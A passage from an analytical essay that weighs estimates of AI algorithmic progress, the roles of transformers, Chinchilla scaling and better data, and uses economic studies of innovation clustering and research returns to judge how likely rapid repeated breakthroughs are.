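Most later estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16× reduction in computation per year, and a mean with subjective weights is 60×.

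Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, collected the published estimates in February 2026. They include one he made with other colleagues in 2025, using three methods that produced three different answers, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, also from 2025.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, with updated data) |
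| MIRI, 2025 | 20×, as an overall expectation | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho and others, 2025: main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and others, 2025: simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and others, 2025: direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

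These estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and measures how well models predict text. The newer estimates mostly use scores on tests of ability, which also rise when developers improve later stages of training or choose data that resembles the tests.

MIRI measures how little computation a developer needs to match what others have already done. One way to catch up is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. The gain appears to be more than thirtyfold only because it excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

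Estimates of progress are also higher when they track record-holding models instead of the average. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Progress shared by all developers was worth a 7.5× increase in computation between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. But among the major developers, the computation used by the smallest model to reach one fairly low score fell fiftyfold. A record-holder benefits from shared progress, its developer's private methods, and whatever made that particular model unusually efficient.

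Small samples cause other problems. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Ho points out that a line through those two models implies a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

Finally, the 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any one time. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others, which is good reason to doubt the assumption.

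Several-fold progress a year is still a reasonable conclusion because quite different methods support it. But the estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress has sped up, and counting breakthroughs requires looking at individual inventions instead.

### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a passage one word at a time, updating a fixed-size memory that it uses to predict the next word. Details from early in the passage tend to fade, and the network can't start processing a word until it has finished the previous one.

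A transformer keeps the earlier words available. At each position, it calculates how relevant each earlier word is and draws information from the most relevant ones, a process called attention. During training it can work on all positions in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer to their formula and estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×.

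The other well-known large gain came from correcting a mistake. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a big model on a little data or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data about equally. Their recipe is known as Chinchilla, after a model they trained with it.

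According to the formulas in the work of Gundlach and colleagues, a developer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP who followed Kaplan's recipe would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the same computation would train a model with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. Matching the Chinchilla model's performance with Kaplan's recipe would take about 3.7 times as much computation. Ho and colleagues estimate this gain at 2× to 4×.

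If the transformer was worth 7.2× and the correction 2× to 4×, a factor of roughly 760 to 1,500 of the 22,000× gain remains unexplained. Many small improvements could account for the rest, and Gundlach and colleagues tested whether they did.

### Undoing the small improvements

The researchers used ablation to measure what individual parts of a modern transformer contribute. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. The model had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

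The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that rescales the signals inside the network. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a gain of 1.67×, a newer way of representing word order 1.44×, and a different function inside each layer 1.17×. Changing how fast the model learns at different stages of training made less than a 5% difference.

Reversing several changes together had a much smaller effect than these figures suggest. The individual gains from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×. Comparing individual training runs, instead of curves fitted to many runs, gives 2.7×. The longer step from an LSTM to a modern transformer also gained less than predicted, 7.9× instead of 21.7×.

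Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A modern car with a Model T engine may be worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the newer parts. Someone who made that swap would overestimate the modern engine's contribution. Anyone who multiplies gains from separate papers risks the same mistake.

Small improvements couldn't explain the missing factor at this small scale. The team's total came to about 76×, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested.

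### A gain that grows with the budget

The missing factor might still exist at larger scales. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and measured how quickly each design improved with more computation. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they set this part at 1.9. The rest fell according to a power law:

L − 1.9 = A/C^α

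C is the training computation, and α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values, ten times as much computation cuts the transformer's avoidable loss by about 19%. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much computation for the same cut, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its computation.

The team estimated the advantage at about 77× for the budgets of 2017. They then extended the curves to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and got these results:

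| Source of gain | Factor | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent innovations therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Better data, small innovations the team missed, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

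If this is right, much of the measured progress needed no new idea. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as those runs grew, the 2024 study's method could show a tenfold improvement in algorithms that hadn't changed. A commenter doubted that the method would make this error, since it can compare models from different years that used the same amount of computation. The objection is fair, but few such comparisons exist because computing budgets rose almost every year.

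The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network work on each piece of text. As training budgets grow, these models improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay exactly 2× better than ordinary transformers.

### Five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of this reconstruction is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching 2023 levels of training compute means extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute, so the 352× figure is a comparison between real models and a hypothetical one.

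The result is very sensitive to errors in the slope. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. With as much tuning, LSTMs might scale better, which would shrink the gap.

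The estimate of the share is more secure than the estimate of the total, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation the team tried. But the share is calculated only from innovations the team chose to list, and a long tail of small innovations outside that list would reduce it.

### Better data

Ho has another reason to doubt that better algorithms produced most of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, which is his own best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their algorithms don't look that different. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the improvement.

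The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further and argues that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress really comes from better data. He compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, which performs far better despite a nearly identical design. The main difference, he says, is that Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that people test. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers as far as he can tell.

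Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same computation, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain over the six years, and better model recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

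These two gains would multiply to about 44×. However, when Patel and Han measured them together, they found progress of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15×. The shortfall is about as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined algorithms.

The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models and fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as computation grew, until it was better not to filter at all. Patel and Han also suggest that the main value of new model designs may have been to make huge training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

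In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach writes that people can mistake better use of data for better data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over. A later model matched GPT-2's results with far less training, using a newer dataset and seeing most of the text only once, but some of that saving came from avoiding the repetition. He guesses that better data alone reduced the training needed by a factor of 2 to 4.

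Better data came from many new ways of extracting text from web pages, filtering it, mixing sources and writing synthetic examples. A twelvefold gain over six years could therefore have come without a breakthrough. A single filtering method worth 3× would count as a breakthrough, but Patel and Han compared whole datasets and didn't measure the methods separately.

### What $73 buys

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five categories: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, adjustments for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities that efficiency doesn't describe well. He estimates a gain of perhaps 10× from the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, by roughly multiplying several guesses. He assumes 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested,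 and another 2× for changes they left out.

He thinks hardware adjustments can't produce exponential progress for long because they have a ceiling. For instance, a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. One of his commenters listed published figures for the share of their chips' theoretical speed that large training runs achieved, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, less than a twofold difference. Engineers worked hard to keep ever larger clusters that busy, but their work hardly shows up as a gain in efficiency.

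Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the training cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6×, learning algorithms 5×, hardware adjustments 2.5× and better data 8×, which multiply to 600.

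Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so the match shows only that his account is possible. Gundlach analysed Karpathy's earlier reproduction of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. He attributed about a 10× fall in price to hardware over five years, more than Byrnes attributes to hardware over seven. Both agree that no single change explains the whole fall.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024, gives a cleaner record because all participants use the same dataset and eight chips of the same type. They compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Gundlach compared their results with GPT-2 and estimated that efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30× in all. In a version with a larger model, the vast majority of records beat the previous one by only a modest factor.

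So small improvements can add up to a lot. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun implies a gain of about 6.8×, while the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues predict only 2.85×. Gundlach suspects that participants have tuned their methods to the contest and that some tricks won't work on larger models, but he also thinks his team's paper probably missed some innovations. Because the contest fixes the data and, roughly, the model's size, it measures how far people can refine an existing design and was always unlikely to produce a new one as important as the transformer.

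### Computation at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues consider computation more important than any of these improvements. They estimate that higher training computation explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The top model's training computation grew nearly 5,000-fold over their study period, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

Their formula gives each tenfold increase in computation the same effect at every scale and date. If transformers and other methods become more valuable in larger runs, the formula counts that benefit as an effect of computation. The result therefore fits the scale-dependent account of Gundlach and colleagues and doesn't show that algorithms were unimportant. It also covers only the period from late 2022 onward, when the transformer was already standard.

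Below the frontier, the differences between developers are harder to explain. Microsoft's models came out about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. Even after accounting for the developer and the date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Important methods that companies have kept private may explain some of these differences. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Millidge and Ho cite as examples of what carefully chosen or synthetic data can do, so private data may matter as much as private algorithms.

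### Counting the large gains

Reasoning models are the most recent large gain in this record. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises Ho and Berg's finding as an improvement as big as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Their central estimate was 10×, but the range around it included no gain. Long reasoning also makes these models more expensive to run.

The list of single methods with a measured gain of at least threefold is short:

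| Method | Estimated gain | At least threefold? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 7.2× (Ho and colleagues); 77× at 2017 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | Yes |
| Chinchilla correction (2022) | 2× to 4× (Ho and colleagues); 3.7× at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | Borderline |
| Reasoning training (2024) | about 10× on some tests (Ho and Berg) | Probably |

Three gains in the eight years from 2017 to 2024 is a rate of about 0.4 a year. Starting in 2012 lowers the rate to about 0.2. The shorter period begins and ends with a breakthrough, which inflates its rate. The count for the longer period may leave out early gains that nobody has measured, and it omits AlexNet because the list covers only language models.

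Whether the Chinchilla correction belongs on even this short list depends on the size of the training run. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the gain from the correction is only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, passes 3× at about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and reaches about 7× at 10²³ FLOP. Excluding it lowers the rate since 2017 to 0.25 a year.

Other methods might belong on the list. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with a 2× gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰. According to Ho's summary, the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied for improving a model after pretraining were usually worth 5× to 30× each. Those gains, like InstructGPT's, apply to particular tests. The list would be much longer if a threefold gain on any one test were enough, and it might contain only the transformer if the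 gain had to hold across most tests.

Three events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant average rate, three in eight years is compatible with a rate of about 0.08 to 1.1 a year, using a 95% interval. Even the upper end is well below the working standard of three a year, which would have required 24 gains of this size over the eight years. Adding mixture of experts and a handful of post-training techniques wouldn't bring the total close to 24. Only a large number of unpublished breakthroughs would, and although the differences between developers are compatible with some, we can't tell from them how many there were.

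## Whether breakthroughs come in clusters

Language models had three large gains between 2017 and 2024, an average of about 0.4 a year, but the average doesn't show how they were spaced. If large gains tend to cluster, a field could go ten years without one and then have several within months. Economists have debated since 1939 whether major innovations cluster, and have tested the idea on lists of innovations going back to the eighteenth century.

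### Schumpeter's waves and Kuznets's doubts

In *Business Cycles* (1939), the economist Joseph Schumpeter described industrial capitalism as a series of long waves, each with a few decades of fast growth followed by a few of slow growth. He dated the first wave from 1787 to 1842, the second from 1843 to 1897, and the start of the third to 1898. In his account, each upswing came from radical innovations that created new industries, such as the railways. Imitators then crowded in, profits fell, and growth slowed until other innovations started the next wave.

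The economist Simon Kuznets reviewed Schumpeter's book in 1940 and raised three objections. He argued that Schumpeter hadn't shown that the waves existed in output as well as in prices, had no data showing that radical innovations came in bunches, as his theory required, and hadn't explained convincingly why they should. Alfred Kleinknecht, who summarises these objections in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987), is one of Schumpeter's main defenders on this question, but he concedes that Kuznets was essentially right on all three.

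Scholars also disagree about how much bunching Schumpeter claimed. Silverberg (2003) writes in *Long Waves* that Schumpeter never insisted that an innovation had to belong to a cluster to start a wave. A radical innovation attracts a swarm of imitations and improvements, but that doesn't mean unrelated radical innovations tend to arrive together. In AI, likewise, the reasoning models that other companies released after OpenAI's o1 were a swarm around one breakthrough.

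### Lists of basic innovations

Testing for clusters requires a dated list of what this literature calls basic innovations. Kleinknecht's example is replacing the horse-drawn car with railways, as opposed to improving it.

In 1975 Gerhard Mensch concluded from such a list that basic innovations cluster in the depths of depressions, such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that companies neglect radical ideas while their existing products make money, and risk trying them only when profits collapse. John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete objected that he had picked his cases somewhat arbitrarily from a book that was never meant to be a representative sample. They added that the book dealt more with inventions than with their first commercial use. They found weaker clustering, mostly at the start of economic upswings.

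Kleinknecht combined Mensch's list with two later ones, by van Duijn and by Haustein and Neuwirth, for 311 cases in all. He counted an innovation once for each list that included it, so that cases on which the compilers agreed would carry more weight. He then compared periods whose dates came from the ups and downs of the economy, shifted twelve years earlier on the theory that innovation leads growth. The yearly averages for Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone show the pattern he found:

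| Period | Basic innovations a year |
|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | 1.44 |

A t-test, which estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large between two averages, suggested that these swings were real. Kleinknecht found very little evidence of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century. He also found similar but weaker swings in a separate collection of about 1,000 British "breakthrough" patents. That check used only product patents, and he mentions in a note that process patents show a different pattern. This makes his result harder to apply to AI, because an algorithm is more like a process than a product.

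Solomos Solomou argued that the innovation lists were compatible with random shocks. Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had looked for waves in the wrong periods. Neither compared the data with what a random process would produce.

### What chance looks like

Suppose that breakthroughs arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate of μ a year. The number in any one year then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k breakthroughs as

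P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With μ = 0.4, the chance of no breakthroughs in a year is 67.0%, the chance of one is 26.8%, and the chance of two is 5.4%. That leaves about 0.8% for three or more, or one year in 126.

Breakthroughs that arrive at random are unevenly spaced. At a rate of 0.4 a year, the average wait is two and a half years, but each breakthrough has an 18% chance of being followed by another within six months. People who later see such a close pair may find a pattern where there is none.

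If breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the yearly counts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. A larger variance, called overdispersion, means there are more empty years and more crowded ones than a Poisson process would produce.

### Silverberg and Verspagen's test

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, started from the Poisson process. They needed a new series, partly because Kleinknecht's way of combining lists could count an innovation more than once, which would have invalidated a test for overdispersion. Counting every innovation three times triples the mean but multiplies the variance by nine, so even random arrivals would look clustered. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counted each innovation once, and used the earliest date when the lists disagreed.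 The series runs from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year.

They also had to deal with the long-term rise in the rate of innovation. According to a trend that de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted to the same series, the rate grew from roughly 0.3 a year to 2.8. Anyone who pooled all 213 years would find far too many empty years and far too many crowded ones, simply because the empty ones came early and the crowded ones late. Poisson regression handles this by letting the rate change over time. Silverberg and Verspagen's preferred version has a curved trend,

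ln λ(t) = a + bt + ct²

where λ(t) is the expected number of innovations in year t, and the method finds the values of a, b and c that make the observed counts most likely. They then compared this model with a negative binomial model, which has the same trend but lets the variance exceed the mean:

variance = λ + αλ²

If α is zero, the arrivals are Poisson. The larger α is, the stronger the clustering.

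Silverberg and Verspagen defined clustering in several precise ways before they ran their tests. The weakest definition requires only overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more around the trend than chance would predict. A stronger form is persistence, in which crowded years tend to follow crowded years. An example from Silverberg's later work is the Nile's floods, where years of high water follow one another much more often than they would by chance. Long-wave theorists usually have in mind a still stronger form, in which clusters return at regular intervals.

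The negative binomial model fitted significantly better than a Poisson model, even one with a more complicated trend, so the innovations did cluster in the weakest sense. But according to Silverberg, every test for persistence or regular cycles was negative. The clusters seemed purely random, with no sign that one innovation set off others. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that researchers who explain long economic waves by clusters of innovations had claimed more than the statistical evidence supported.

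This is the best evidence in the debate, because earlier tests had serious flaws. The t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small counts, and comparing selected periods can make random highs and lows look like waves. Choosing the periods from the economy rather than from the innovations, as Kleinknecht did, doesn't remove this second problem. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, describes a simulated economy in which innovations arrive without waves and the economy amplifies their random ups and downs after a delay. Dating waves by that economy produces a strong correlation with innovation, and even apparent support for Mensch's idea that depressions trigger innovation.

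### Five cycles in the same data

De Groot and Franses used Silverberg and Verspagen's series but reached the very different conclusion that the innovations follow five cycles, which together produce clusters. They ran 66 trial regressions, one for each cycle length from 1 to 66 years, and each included a steady trend and a single cycle. The fit was best at about 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, so they put those five cycles into one model.

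De Groot and Franses's figures support less than that. The 13-year and 34-year cycles are not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce results as strong about 11% and 34% of the time. For the 5-year, 24-year and 61-year cycles, the corresponding figures are 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.01%. But they chose the cycles that fitted best and then tested them on the same data. A crude correction for having tried 66 lengths is to multiply each figure by 66, after which only the 61-year cycle remains significant.

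That cycle has other problems. The 213-year record is long enough for only three and a half repetitions. De Groot and Franses allowed for a steady growth rate, but Silverberg and Verspagen had found that a curved trend fitted better. A model without the curve could mistake part of it for a slow cycle. A Poisson regression also overstates the certainty of its results if the counts are overdispersed. In a worked example by the statistician Germán Rodríguez, correcting for a variance 1.8 times the mean widens the margins of error by 35%.

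The cycles don't have a stable relationship with the economy either. Up to 1850, low points in innovation coincided with low points in the economic long wave, but from 1883 high points in innovation coincided with them instead. De Groot and Franses say they can't tell which pattern will continue. Silverberg suggests that people keep finding cycles of fifty to sixty years because of the length of their data. If a series fluctuates on every time scale, its strongest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record, and economists in the twentieth century had 100 to 150 years of statistics.

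Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, reanalysed several authors' series of major innovations and concluded that there was a good case for rehabilitating Schumpeter's hypothesis. Even if they are right, the timing of the waves gives no reason to expect a cluster of breakthroughs in the next few years. Kleinknecht predicted in 1987 that the next surge of radical innovations would come in the 1980s and 1990s. The 61-year cycle, extended forward, peaked in 2002 and reaches its next low in about 2032.

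### The trouble with lists

All of these studies depend on judgements about what to include and when it happened. One list may date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing. Most such disagreements are only a few years, so they have little effect on whether a fifty-year wave appears. But moving a single date by one year can create or remove a year with three breakthroughs.

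Selection is harder to correct. A compiler who knows one period better than another will list more innovations from it. The lists also aren't entirely independent, since the two later ones were compiled with knowledge of Mensch's. The most recent innovations tend to be missing because their importance isn't clear yet, which is why Kleinknecht called his evidence of a decline in the 1960s very preliminary. Every list also gives its entries equal or nearly equal weight, although only some of them changed whole economies.

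Even the measured overdispersion could partly reflect these problems. If the compilers covered some years more thoroughly than others, the recorded rate would vary from year to year even if the true rate didn't. Breakthroughs may therefore be less clustered than they appear in the data.

The list of large gains in language models is far too short for such tests. It has three entries, from 2017, 2022 and 2024. Three events placed at random in eight years would fall in three different years about 66% of the time, but strongly clustered events could easily do so too.

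### One crowded year and three in a row

Because the AI record is too short to measure overdispersion, it makes sense to assume a good deal of it and see how much difference it makes. Suppose α is 1, so that the variance is μ + μ². The negative binomial distribution then gives a simple formula for the chance of three or more breakthroughs in a year:

P(3 or more) = (μ ÷ (1 + μ))³

For μ = 0.4 this is about 2.3%, nearly three times the Poisson figure. The chance of at least one such year in a decade rises from 8% to 21%, so one crowded year would need no special explanation.

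A sustained run of breakthroughs is a separate question, because the table assumes that each year's count is independent of the last and that arrivals are Poisson except where it mentions overdispersion.

| Average rate per year | Chance of three or more in a given year | Chance of three such years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.4, with strong overdispersion | 2.3% | 1 in 79,000 |
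| 0.8 | 4.7% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 1.1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.7 | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 4.2 | 79% | 1 in 2 |

A wave of the size Kleinknecht found would raise the rate to roughly 0.8 a year, since the average in his busy periods was about double that in his quiet ones. A rate of 1.1 is the top of the range consistent with the AI record. Neither rate makes a run of crowded years likely. The rate would have to reach about 2.7 a year, nearly seven times the historical rate, for a single crowded year to be as likely as not, and more than ten times the historical rate for three in a row.

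Overdispersion doesn't lower this requirement. With α = 1, the rate has to reach about 3.8 a year before a crowded year is as likely as not, because clustering also produces more empty years. Clustering makes an occasional burst more likely in a field with a low average, but it makes steady high output harder.

The same numbers show roughly how a forecaster should react to a burst. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% chance that the rate has risen to 2.7 breakthroughs a year and a 99% chance that it is still 0.4 with strong overdispersion. After one year with three or more breakthroughs, the probability that the rate has risen should go up to about 18%, so chance is still the more likely explanation. After a second consecutive year like that, the probability should be about 82%.

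### What could cause a cluster, and how long it would last

The calculation for overdispersion assumed that years are independent. If whatever causes good years lasts, runs become more likely. One way to produce the negative binomial distribution is to pick the underlying rate at random and then draw Poisson arrivals at that rate. If each year gets its own random rate, the probability of three crowded years in a row is 1 in 79,000. If all three years share one random rate, the probability is about 1 in 1,000, although any single year is exactly as likely to be crowded as before.

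*Negative binomial regression*, a statistics tutorial, gives two general causes of overdispersion. The underlying rate may vary for unmeasured reasons, or one event may make further events more likely. Both occur in innovation.

A shared enabling technology raises the rate of breakthroughs for everyone who can use it. Silverberg's *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* proposes that long waves in the economy are best understood as clusters of interrelated technologies. It cites two cases from the economist Carlota Perez, who has a similar view: electrical innovations between the 1870s and 1900, and electronic ones from the late 1930s to the 1970s, which used valves, then transistors, then integrated circuits. These clusters lasted for decades, so a shared technology could sustain a run of breakthroughs. Cheaper computation may already be doing this in AI by letting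 researchers test more ideas. But computation was getting cheaper throughout the years that produced 0.4 large gains a year, so for breakthroughs to come rapidly, it would have to start helping much more than it has.

One discovery can also open the way to others, as the first ceramic superconductor did. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, model inventors as searching among possible technologies close to the ones they already have. Progress can stall at a gap and then move quickly once someone finds a way across. In this model, more radical innovations are more clustered, even though the model does not assume a long wave.

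How long such a burst lasts depends on how many further breakthroughs each one sets off. If that number averages m, and m is less than 1, a burst contains 1 ÷ (1 − m) breakthroughs on average, including the original. With m = 0.5, that is two. For bursts to average nine breakthroughs, enough for three a year over three years, m must be about 0.89, so nearly every breakthrough would have to lead to another as large. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect m to fall. In its model of economic growth, each new technology allows a firm to make a series of improvements, which get harder until the firm runs out of ideas. Growth continues only because other firms bring in new technologies.

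Silverberg and Verspagen found no sign that one discovery sets off others, but their data combine innovations from the whole economy. A discovery in chemistry could lead to five more in the same field, and the cluster could still be hard to detect among unrelated advances in transport and electronics. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against economy-wide waves than against a burst within one field.

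Adding researchers, by contrast, raises the average rate of breakthroughs. The higher rate can last as long as the researchers keep working and large gains remain to be found. Past increases of this kind were slow. Silverberg reports that the rate of basic innovations grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year, and at that pace a nearly sevenfold rise would take 190 to 380 years. AI research has grown much faster, and automation could multiply it again within a few years. But a sevenfold increase in researchers would produce a sevenfold increase in breakthroughs only if nothing else limited the rate.

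## What slows research when effort multiplies

Automation could multiply the number of AI researchers many times. But more researchers use up the easier ideas, compete for chips to run experiments, and duplicate one another's work. Some of their ideas may help only in training runs larger than anyone can afford.

### Harder ideas

The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

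Although ideas got much harder to find, chip research still had good returns as measured by r, the number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of research effort. The number of transistors on the best chips doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. This treats yearly and cumulative effort as growing at the same rate, which is roughly true when growth is steady.

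The economy as a whole has had far lower returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the formula

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The paper sets λ to 3/4 and β to 2.4. In this formula r equals λ ÷ β, or about 0.31, so technology doubles only once for every three doublings of research effort. That effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, which means it doubled about every sixteen years.

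Even with returns this low, progress can be very fast if the number of researchers grows fast enough. By the paper's calculation, if the number of effective researchers grew fivefold each year for a decade, technology would improve about fiftyfold, as much as in 300 years at the usual rate. But the calculation assumes this growth, so it doesn't show that better software alone could produce it.

### Estimating r for AI software

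Under the working standard for rapid and repeated breakthroughs, training efficiency would grow nearly 20,000-fold in three years. To achieve this, cumulative research would have to grow about 140-fold if r is 2, nearly 20,000-fold if r is 1, and nearly 400-million-fold if r is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a simple estimate of r for cases where algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily. It is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The growth rate of effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each input.

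Published figures allow a rough calculation. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown 2× to 3× a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3× a year. In one study, researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing models. If staff growth, taken as 2.5× a year, gets a third of the weight and chip growth gets the rest, research effort grows about 3× a year. The answer then depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one accepts.

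| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of estimate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier-sized models | 0.8 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 1.1 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, as do the more careful estimates that Anson Ho reviews in his essay for Epoch AI. He thinks several of those estimates are too low because they assume progress of only 3× a year. He writes that assuming 10× instead would raise them several-fold, but under the definition used here it would roughly double them.

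The measure of research effort is just as uncertain. Headcounts include salespeople, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computation they use to run AI systems that do research. The estimates also cover different years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says good estimates of the returns to AI research are difficult to obtain.

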